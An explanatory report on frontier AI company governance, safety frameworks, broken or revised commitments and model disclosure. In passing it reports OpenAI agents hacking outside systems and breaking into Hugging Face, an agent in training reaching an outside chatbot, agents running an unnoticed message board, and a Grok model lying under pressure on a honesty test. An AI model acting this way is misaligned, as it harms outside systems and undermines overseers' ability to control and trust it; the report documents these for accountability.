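A risk function should have the power to stop a launch, because otherwise its staff can only persuade, like the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed. Internal auditors shouldn't approve launches, since they would later be checking their own decisions. They are more useful for asking questions that nobody on the launch team has a reason to ask. In the spring of 2026, for example, an auditor at OpenAI could have asked which tests ran without monitoring of the models' reasoning, and who had decided that. The answer would have exposed one of the gaps behind the July incident.

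More layers of review can also lead each team to take less care. Some product managers in Smith and colleagues' interviews assumed that another team had dealt with the ethics, and a test team that knows three groups will review its work may check it less thoroughly. Somebody therefore has to remain responsible for the original result.

Most frontier developers' written frameworks barely include the upper layers of governance. Of the areas Stelling and colleagues scored, governance had the widest gap between the median (20%) and combined best practice (75%), and the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion because it describes its Responsible Scaling Officer in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks also leave unclear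 who makes the final decision or has a veto.

Some of these arrangements may exist without appearing in a safety framework. Alphabet and Meta, as large listed companies, have internal auditors for matters such as finance. It is unclear whether those auditors ever examine dangerous-capability tests, but the companies could easily say.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

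The first undertaking is to have internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether models hack into systems without permission. The teams responsible for the risk run these controls. The second undertaking is for an internal team, similar to internal audit, to check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. The third is for an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls as well. The fourth is for an independent board committee to oversee all this, receive reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors, and make sure the company deals with their findings.

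The reporting line to the board committee is the best feature. If auditors report to it directly, the chief executive can't decide which of their findings the directors see. Carrying out the second undertaking would also be a substantial change for a company whose safety framework doesn't mention internal audit.

The largest omission from the four undertakings is a separate risk function with a say in launch decisions. In Mascellino's account, the checkers assess whether controls are working, and no undertaking gives anyone the power to hold back a model. A company could monitor a model well, pass both audits, report everything to its board and still release something dangerous. The undertakings also let each company decide what makes an auditor independent, whether to publish any findings, and how soon it must fix a fault.

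The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and refers only vaguely to possible future laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Amodei's description seems closer to the truth. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Another auditor wouldn't have helped much if the executives had dismissed its warnings too.

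### The OpenAI board crisis of 2023

Formally, a board is the strongest layer, because it can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board tried this on 17 November 2023. At the time a non-profit controlled the company, and its directors had to put the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity ahead of any duty to investors. Four of the six removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave the public and the staff almost no further explanation.

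Altman returned within five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

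Nobody disputed the board's legal authority. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the previous directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. But the people who could leave and take the company's value with them had the real power.

The crisis is weaker evidence that money overrides safety than is often assumed. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also handled it badly. More employees might have stayed if the board had shown them specific evidence and lined up a respected successor. Delaying a product by a month is also much easier than dismissing a popular founder, and few engineers would resign over a delay. A board that wants usable power over safety may therefore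 do better with authority over individual releases than with the threat of dismissal alone.

### OpenAI's foundation and its company

In October 2025, OpenAI's non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

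The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained conditions before allowing the change. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the Foundation's board, can require safeguards and even halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was not given a seat on the company's board, which should make it easier for him to disagree with the company's directors.

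On paper, this arrangement is stronger than what OpenAI had in 2023. The committee has a specific power it can use without dismissing anybody, and two state officials have a legal interest in whether OpenAI keeps to the terms. The company can also raise money in an ordinary way, so investors have less reason to fight the structure.

One objection to this structure is that the Foundation's directors would mostly be checking themselves, because almost the same directors sat on both boards when OpenAI set it up. Another is that the Foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares. According to Basu, OpenAI was seeking new money in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Even if later funding rounds had reduced the Foundation's stake to 20%, it would be worth $280 billion at that price, and a delay that cut the value of the shares by a tenth would cost the Foundation $28 billion.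 Its directors could sincerely believe that the money would do more good than the delay.

The committee also depends on management to tell it what is happening. Even the leaders who handled OpenAI's July outage hadn't heard about the agents' message board, and part-time directors are unlikely to have known more. Altman has said that OpenAI will put off selling shares to the public until it can "make confident safety decisions", so he at least concedes that a listing would add to the pressure.

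### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no foundation controls it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold shares in the company. Anthropic's filing for a public share sale, dated 26 October 2026, disclosed that a single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything other than those board seats, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company they own, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined on those matters.

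This protects the company from investors who want to force a release. Suppose Anthropic held back a model for six months and its share price fell by a third. In an ordinary company, angry investors could elect new directors, who could appoint a chief executive willing to release the model. At Anthropic, they couldn't outvote the founders or replace the trust's directors. The trustees also have less to lose personally from a delay than the OpenAI Foundation has as an institution.

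The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing the vote. Doing so would weaken their financial reasons to rush, but it would also leave them with full control and only a fifth of their original financial stake. This mismatch between control and stake is the usual complaint against shares with extra votes.

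A more serious objection is that the structure protects good and bad founders equally well. Outside shareholders can't easily force the company to be either reckless or careful. If the founders persuaded themselves that a risky launch was justified, perhaps because a rival was close, the trust would be the main internal body able to resist. But the trustees are outsiders who rely heavily on Anthropic for information, and Anthropic helped design the trust.

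The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, which it intended as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. How well the trust could withstand determined founders depends on the size of that majority and on whether the founders' special share counts towards it.

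Google DeepMind, by contrast, has no trust or foundation of its own that could refuse a launch its parent company, Alphabet, wanted. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of its votes through a special class of shares. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended those talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. But because Alphabet makes large profits from other businesses, DeepMind can delay a model more easily than a company that has to raise money every year.

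If the directors elected by Anthropic's trust wanted to hold back a model and the chief executive refused, they could vote to replace the chief executive. This gives the trust a formal power similar to the one OpenAI's directors used in 2023. After such a vote, the directors would have to convince thousands of employees, many of them shareholders, that the evidence justified it. They would be much better able to do that if they had read the safety case before the argument began.

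## What companies do when a commitment becomes costly

When a company's own rules stand in the way of a launch, it can obey them, openly break them, interpret them narrowly or rewrite them. In the cases that outsiders documented from August 2025 to November 2026, developers interpreted promises narrowly or rewrote them, and a few times they slowed down and accepted the consequences.

### A narrow reading: GPT-5.3-Codex

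OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company classified as High for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. These safeguards should catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them while their own staff are using it.

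OpenAI did not have such safeguards at the required standard. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the model's system card, reports that the company had monitored internal use for five months. But this monitoring reviewed the model's actions after the fact, so it could not prevent harm well enough to meet the standard. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the clause was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. It did not think this model had that ability.

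The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. Alongside the requirements, it describes the risks behind them, including the risk that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could defeat the controls OpenAI uses to monitor it. The drafters may well have meant the misalignment safeguards to address only that risk, but they didn't make long-range autonomy a condition of the requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis written before the dispute, interpreted the clause as "probably" requiring the safeguards for any High model.

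Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. It also alleged that OpenAI broke state law, which OpenAI denies.

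A bigger weakness is that OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, the ability on which its exemption depended, and relied on substitute measures and expert judgement. The evidence in its system card is mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage cyberattacks, but OpenAI thought its own exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model make progress over tens of hours. Given this uncertainty, a cautious company would have assumed that the exemption did not apply.

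A few months earlier, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework guarantees no mitigation practices. OpenAI skipped the safeguard that would have applied to its own staff's work, but it did apply several others to this model. Outside specialists spent 3,526 hours attacking one of the misuse filters.

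### A narrow reading: Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode on 12 February 2026. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies.

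When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along and that the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

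This case is weaker than the one against OpenAI. The sentence Gallagher quotes commits Google to evaluating the model, and Google says it did. The complaint is mainly that nobody outside Google could read the results. The two scores also come from different modes, so an earlier version of Deep Think would have been a fairer baseline. Still, Google's first answer relied on the name of the underlying model, while its commitment concerns what an update can do. If the inference about Gemini 3.1 Pro is right, that answer was also misleading.

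### A limit that xAI disregarded

xAI published its full safety framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. It contained an unusually clear limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. One week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

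xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. There is a reasonable argument behind this, since a test of honesty in conversation may reveal little about a programming tool. But if xAI believed that, it could have written the exception into a document it had published only seven days before. Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater risk with coding models, because they act on computers by themselves.

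The precise limit made the breach easy to see but didn't prevent it. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which complied with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it can only be just below the limit if it measures dishonesty.) It is hard to tell from a one-point margin whether xAI had made its models more honest in general or had worked on this score. The limit was also lenient, because a model could lie in almost half of the test's cases and still comply.

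### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to stop building more powerful models, or to hold back their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave three reasons that reinforce one another. Tests were too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company would find it very hard, or even impossible, to implement the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining those safeguards loosely, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

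Holden Karnofsky, who had been pushing for the change since February 2025, explains his reasoning in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He understood the old policy to require Anthropic, at the higher thresholds, to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without halting development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such thresholds within two years, so the company might soon have to pause.

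Karnofsky also doubted that a pause by one company would help, because he believed some rivals not far behind would see it as an opportunity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told TIME, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that stopping would not have helped anyone and that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

A pause might still be worthwhile as a warning, if it persuaded governments to act. Karnofsky responds that there is a wide grey zone in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, despite a well-funded controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped all its work because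 of evidence like that would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

In the meantime, the promise put pressure on risk assessments, and Karnofsky worries that it also skewed Anthropic's security work. Staff worked hard to limit how fast data can leave the company's network, which makes model weights harder to steal, and may have neglected many small, ordinary improvements.

The argument about feasibility is the strongest of these because Anthropic can cite a report in which the research organisation RAND calls the strictest level of protection "currently not possible". The argument about rivals is harder to judge because Karnofsky chooses not to name the companies he has in mind. He also accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he has written them down only in a private document and says he can't define them well enough to make a commitment. That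 is a fair reason not to make one, but it leaves outsiders without a commitment they can hold the company to.

### Was it ever a promise?

Many critics accept much of this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He complained, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that a company should be held to account for breaking a promise even when breaking it is the right decision.

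On this view, the issue is how Anthropic had presented the policy. Habryka says that employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses. When someone complained online that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the critic clearly hadn't read it. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, a commenter recalls staff contrasting the policy with vaguer promises and inviting him to hold Anthropic to it.

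Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the policy's promises, and that breaking them makes it harder to trust Anthropic in future. He compares this to an earlier belief that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. He says people made major life decisions because of that belief, and that he saw no sign that anyone at the company had corrected it. He says Anthropic would now claim it never firmly promised either thing, and asks why, in that case, anyone should rely on the new commitments.

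Earlier versions of the policy allowed exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". GovAI explains that the second version had a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government. Careful readers could have known that the promise was conditional. But the condition was that a rival went first, and Mowshowitz points out that version 3.0 lets Anthropic be the first to cross a threshold. Karnofsky concedes that the company is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself.

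Anthropic's policy changed what the company did for more than two years, most clearly on jailbreaks, and the company dropped its promise before it had forced a pause. The harshest criticism, that a promise dropped when it starts to bind was never a promise, therefore goes too far. So does Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, who said he had never had the faintest belief in the policy. But less than nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. That threshold was a reworded version of one that Karnofsky expected to require a pause or slowdown under the old policy.

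### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's existing protections against chemical and biological weapons are in the first group. Protection against theft by states is now a recommendation for the industry. The company also promises "a significant effort" to match any rival's clearly better safeguard if the cost is similar, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

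The closest thing to a replacement for the pause is a rule about going ahead despite a high risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models are just as dangerous, it must describe in its risk report what it knows about their models and safeguards, and what it has done to seek regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then explicitly approve the report. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it themselves.

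Anthropic's new policy makes it harder for the company to take a dangerous decision quietly, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. GovAI expects that Anthropic would cause much less alarm by admitting unacceptable risk in a report while defending a launch than by pausing. GovAI's researchers disliked the policy at first but came to see it more favourably, particularly because the risk reports and published safety goals make the company more transparent. On balance, they would also rather have an honest policy than a strict one that Anthropic wouldn't follow. They suggest commitments that Anthropic could have added with little burden, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

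Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews to push staff towards those goals almost as well as the threat of a pause did, though he calls this an open question. He also doesn't believe any frontier company would pause for long because of such a policy, so he thinks little is lost by admitting it.

Other companies had already made their promises conditional. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* reported such a change in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and several of its reviewers share its concerns, but the frameworks'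 texts largely support the finding.

Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. The prediction was right about promises to pause but less accurate about the policies as a whole, because Anthropic has added reporting duties to its policy that take staff time even though they don't stop a launch.

### OpenAI's pauses

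Companies have nevertheless stopped work at some expense. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI faced pressure to apply its promise to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models involved appeared to have reached that level. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that OpenAI did not answer the question directly. Johnston admitted that the wording left room for dispute, since a Critical model has to find software flaws "of all severity levels" and nobody could say whether these models had.

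Johnston also returned to the February dispute. The agents had worked by themselves for days, so OpenAI could no longer easily argue that its models lacked long-range autonomy. He asked where the missing safeguards were.

OpenAI says it immediately stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restored the work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, the model it had decided on 7 August might be Critical. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays". It told reporters the measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

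This came close to what the framework had promised, but the halt was incomplete because some Astra training continued under new security rules. OpenAI could argue that those rules were the standard it had promised to specify. A critic could reply that the company had only begun to put some of them into practice and was rewriting the framework at the same time. The wording favours OpenAI on this point, because a promise to halt until the company has specified a standard can end once the standard is written. However, the framework separately requires adequate safeguards during development.

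OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after the agent in training reached an outside chatbot. This second pause is somewhat better evidence of good habits, because the agent had done far less damage than the ones in July and OpenAI still gave up 11 days of work on its most valuable models. But both pauses followed containment failures, when state officials were already asking questions. They don't show how OpenAI would respond to a worrying test result that nobody outside the company knew about.

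### Anthropic's refusal and its delay

In late February 2026, the same week it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its Claude models because it wanted to keep its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for the refusal and has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that promises to take a stand later. The refusal shows that Anthropic will give up business and make a powerful enemy over restrictions it cares about. It is weaker evidence that the company would pause training, because a pause would threaten its position in the race.

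On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could last longer. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

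Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay's length. Much of the difference is probably because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, as does work at other companies. The estimate is a good reason not to describe the delay as a slowdown of the field. It is a poorer measure of whether the delay makes anyone safer, because six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a model without postponing the model's abilities.

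Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and they rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Some investors may have thought better security was worth a short wait. Others may have been reacting to weekend rumours, which the company had not confirmed, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One morning's price isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but the rise is evidence against the idea that investors punish every delay. The rise also makes the delay weaker evidence of integrity, because a company sacrifices little by taking a precaution that pleases its shareholders.

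Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead "at many points". The November delay fits that description better than most precautions, because Anthropic chose it without pressure from a public scandal. However, no published commitment required the delay, and Anthropic controlled its length and could end it if a rival pulled ahead. Amodei thinks the industry should go further. In his proposals for legislation, he wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, while Anthropic is trying out a wait of 14 days.

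### Telling an honest revision from erosion

Safety frameworks have to change because some of their early clauses were mistaken. Readers can check five things to judge whether a particular change is an honest correction.

A company that changes a commitment should give notice, so that people who relied on the old version can object or change their plans. Its reasons should be specific enough that someone could show them to be wrong. A change log lets readers see what the company removed as well as what it added. Timing matters too, because a company has a motive to find fault with a rule when that rule is blocking a product. The new version should protect people from the same harm about as well as the old one did, even if by other means.

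The table applies this test to Anthropic's version 3.0 and to OpenAI's note reinterpreting its clause on misalignment safeguards. The note belongs here because it changed what the clause required without changing the text.

| Check | Anthropic's version 3.0 | OpenAI's note on GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Public on the day it took effect | Public with the release it affected |
| Reasons | Long and specific, including admitted mistakes | A paragraph on what OpenAI had meant |
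| Change log | Yes, but no marked-up comparison in the list of versions | None; a promise to clarify future versions |
| Timing | Before the old promise had forced a pause | At the release of the first model the clause covered |
| Equal protection | Existing safeguards stay, but nothing as strong replaces the pause | Monitoring that OpenAI considered below the standard |

Anthropic does fairly well on everything except protection. It was honest about the revision, but the new version makes a weaker promise to the public. Much of the dispute over version 3.0 comes from people treating one of these points as a rebuttal of the other, when both are true. Advance notice would have improved the revision. Karnofsky collected private comments on drafts, but the general public saw the policy only once it was in force.

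OpenAI does badly on all five, even if its account of what it had meant is true. It described its cyber safeguards for the model as a "months-long" effort, so it had time to notice the problem and publish a dated correction before the launch. Critics would still have disagreed with the change, but they could have argued about whether it was wise instead of whether OpenAI had invented its account.

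Outsiders can find it hard to judge the timing of a policy change. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month the company first activated its stronger safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay from just before the launch of Claude Opus 4, shows how quickly critics become suspicious when policy changes and releases come close together. A developer that releases a model every few weeks will struggle to find a date for a policy change that doesn't raise suspicion. It can reduce that suspicion by delaying a weaker rule until after the next release, so that the model in that release still has to meet the old rule.

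A company could also pass this test while making a long series of small reductions, giving notice and good reasons for each, because each version would look almost equal to the one before. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, though not all of those revisions weakened it. If a hypothetical company made eight changes that each kept 90% of the previous version's protection, only 43% of the original would remain (0.9⁸). Readers should therefore compare each new version with the first one as well as the previous one.

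## What companies disclose and how outsiders score them

Developers publish their safety frameworks, so anyone can compare two versions. To find out how a particular model did in its tests, outsiders mostly depend on its system card, which some companies call a model card. Strictly, "model card" is an older term that covers only the model and not the product built around it, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that in practice companies use both names for much the same document.

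### What a system card should let a reader check

A good card lets a reader follow the company's reasoning from the test to the release. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, then proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. They want developers to explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions.

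A model's score of 42% on a virology test is alarming if expert virologists average 25% on the same questions, and probably reassuring if they average 90%. Readers of a card also need to know whether the company tested the model with its refusals switched off, how many attempts it allowed, and whether customers got the version it tested. Above all, the card should state what score would have made the company add safeguards.

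Most model cards contain more information about a model's technology than about its dangers. Across 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found technical categories of information in over 90%, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) criticises developers of models that anyone can download for warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing their tests or the failures they saw. People who download such a model have to add their own protections, so they need to know where the existing ones fail.

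Cards also tend to leave out the controls around the model, such as who can log in, how many requests they can make and what the company records. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) notes this gap and adds that only a few cards keep a running record of faults found after release and how the company fixed them.

Companies sometimes disclose less about a new model than about the one before. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined what developers disclosed about the first and largest stage of training in 41 releases from 17 model families. In 24 comparisons within families, disclosure scores fell more often than they rose. Some total scores held steady or rose even though the newer release left out facts disclosed for an earlier one. The sample isn't representative. Developers also lost credit if they didn't make clear that older documentation still applied, so some of the losses may reflect poor record-keeping.

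*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scorecard of developers' openness, concludes that differences between companies mostly reflect how much each prioritizes transparency, rather than industry-wide pressures. If so, the less open companies could choose to disclose much more.

### The White House and Seoul pledges

Frontier developers have promised governments more than once that they would publish this kind of information. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments, which seven companies accepted in July 2023 and nine more later. They cover adversarial testing, information sharing, protection of model weights, rewards for outsiders who find faults, labelling of AI-generated audio and images, public reports, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The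 companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release, covering the safety tests they had conducted and the model's important limitations. The original text applied only to models more powerful than any already released.

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below their own thresholds. Under paragraph VII, they are to disclose publicly how they do this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal trade secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Under paragraph VIII, they agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models.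 Four more companies signed later. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Neither pledge specifies how soon after a release the public should get its report.

### The case of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had accepted both pledges when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025. The dates below come from *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), and TIME.

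| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google released the model without a card |
| 2 April | A spokesperson said a safety report was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | A Google product head said the release was "experimental", so the card would come later |
| 16 April | Google published a card of six pages (TIME counted eight) with a brief section on safety |
| 28 April | Google added a 17-page document on specific tests |
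| Late June | A longer report appeared |
| 29 August | 60 UK lawmakers published a letter of complaint |

Google had said that the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins", so it would have been hard for the company to argue that the model was too weak for the White House pledge to apply. Nolan and Kahn add that Google had also accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar promise to report publicly.

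Google's defence that the model was "experimental" was poor. Google said it used such releases to collect feedback from a limited rollout before the full launch, but within days it had given the model to all its free users, saying it wanted to reach more people as soon as possible. The public had been using the model for over a month when the document of 28 April reported "significant", though not yet dangerous, improvements in areas including hacking.

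In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with dates. The campaign group's page now lists 63 signatories.

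Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. A spokesperson said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, "undergo rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. Google also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model. But Google had given the UK institute access only after the public release.

The lawmakers' complaint about lateness fit the spirit of the pledges better than the wording. Google did eventually publish its tests, and the lawmakers mentioned the thin model card in their letter but not the longer documents that followed. The UK institute's late access wasn't clearly a breach either, because under the Seoul text companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and share sensitive details with their home government, which for Google is the United States.

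The complaint about paragraph VIII is stronger. In April, Google wrote only that it had used "third-party external testers", with little explanation of how they were involved, and it did not answer journalists' questions about the UK institute. Its August statement was also misleading. It described the institute's checks as part of Google's "development process", so readers would naturally assume that they took place before the launch.

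OpenAI was also slow to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, taking 22 days, and it published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called Google's first card "meager" in remarks reported by Fortune, saw a race to the bottom across the industry. PauseAI UK's director said the group had picked Google partly because DeepMind is based in London.

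### Scoring 16 companies on the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader view of how well companies keep their promises than a single late card can. It divides the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them for all 16 companies. Two researchers answered every question independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%. The whole team then settled the rest.

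Wang and colleagues accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A "no" therefore means that they found no adequate public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise, since only the pledge on public reports required companies to publish anything. They defend the rule by pointing out that the promises were prominent and public, and that the rule lets companies control their own scores.

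The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that generate audio or images and got most of these points automatically, but the other eight still averaged 84%. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations.

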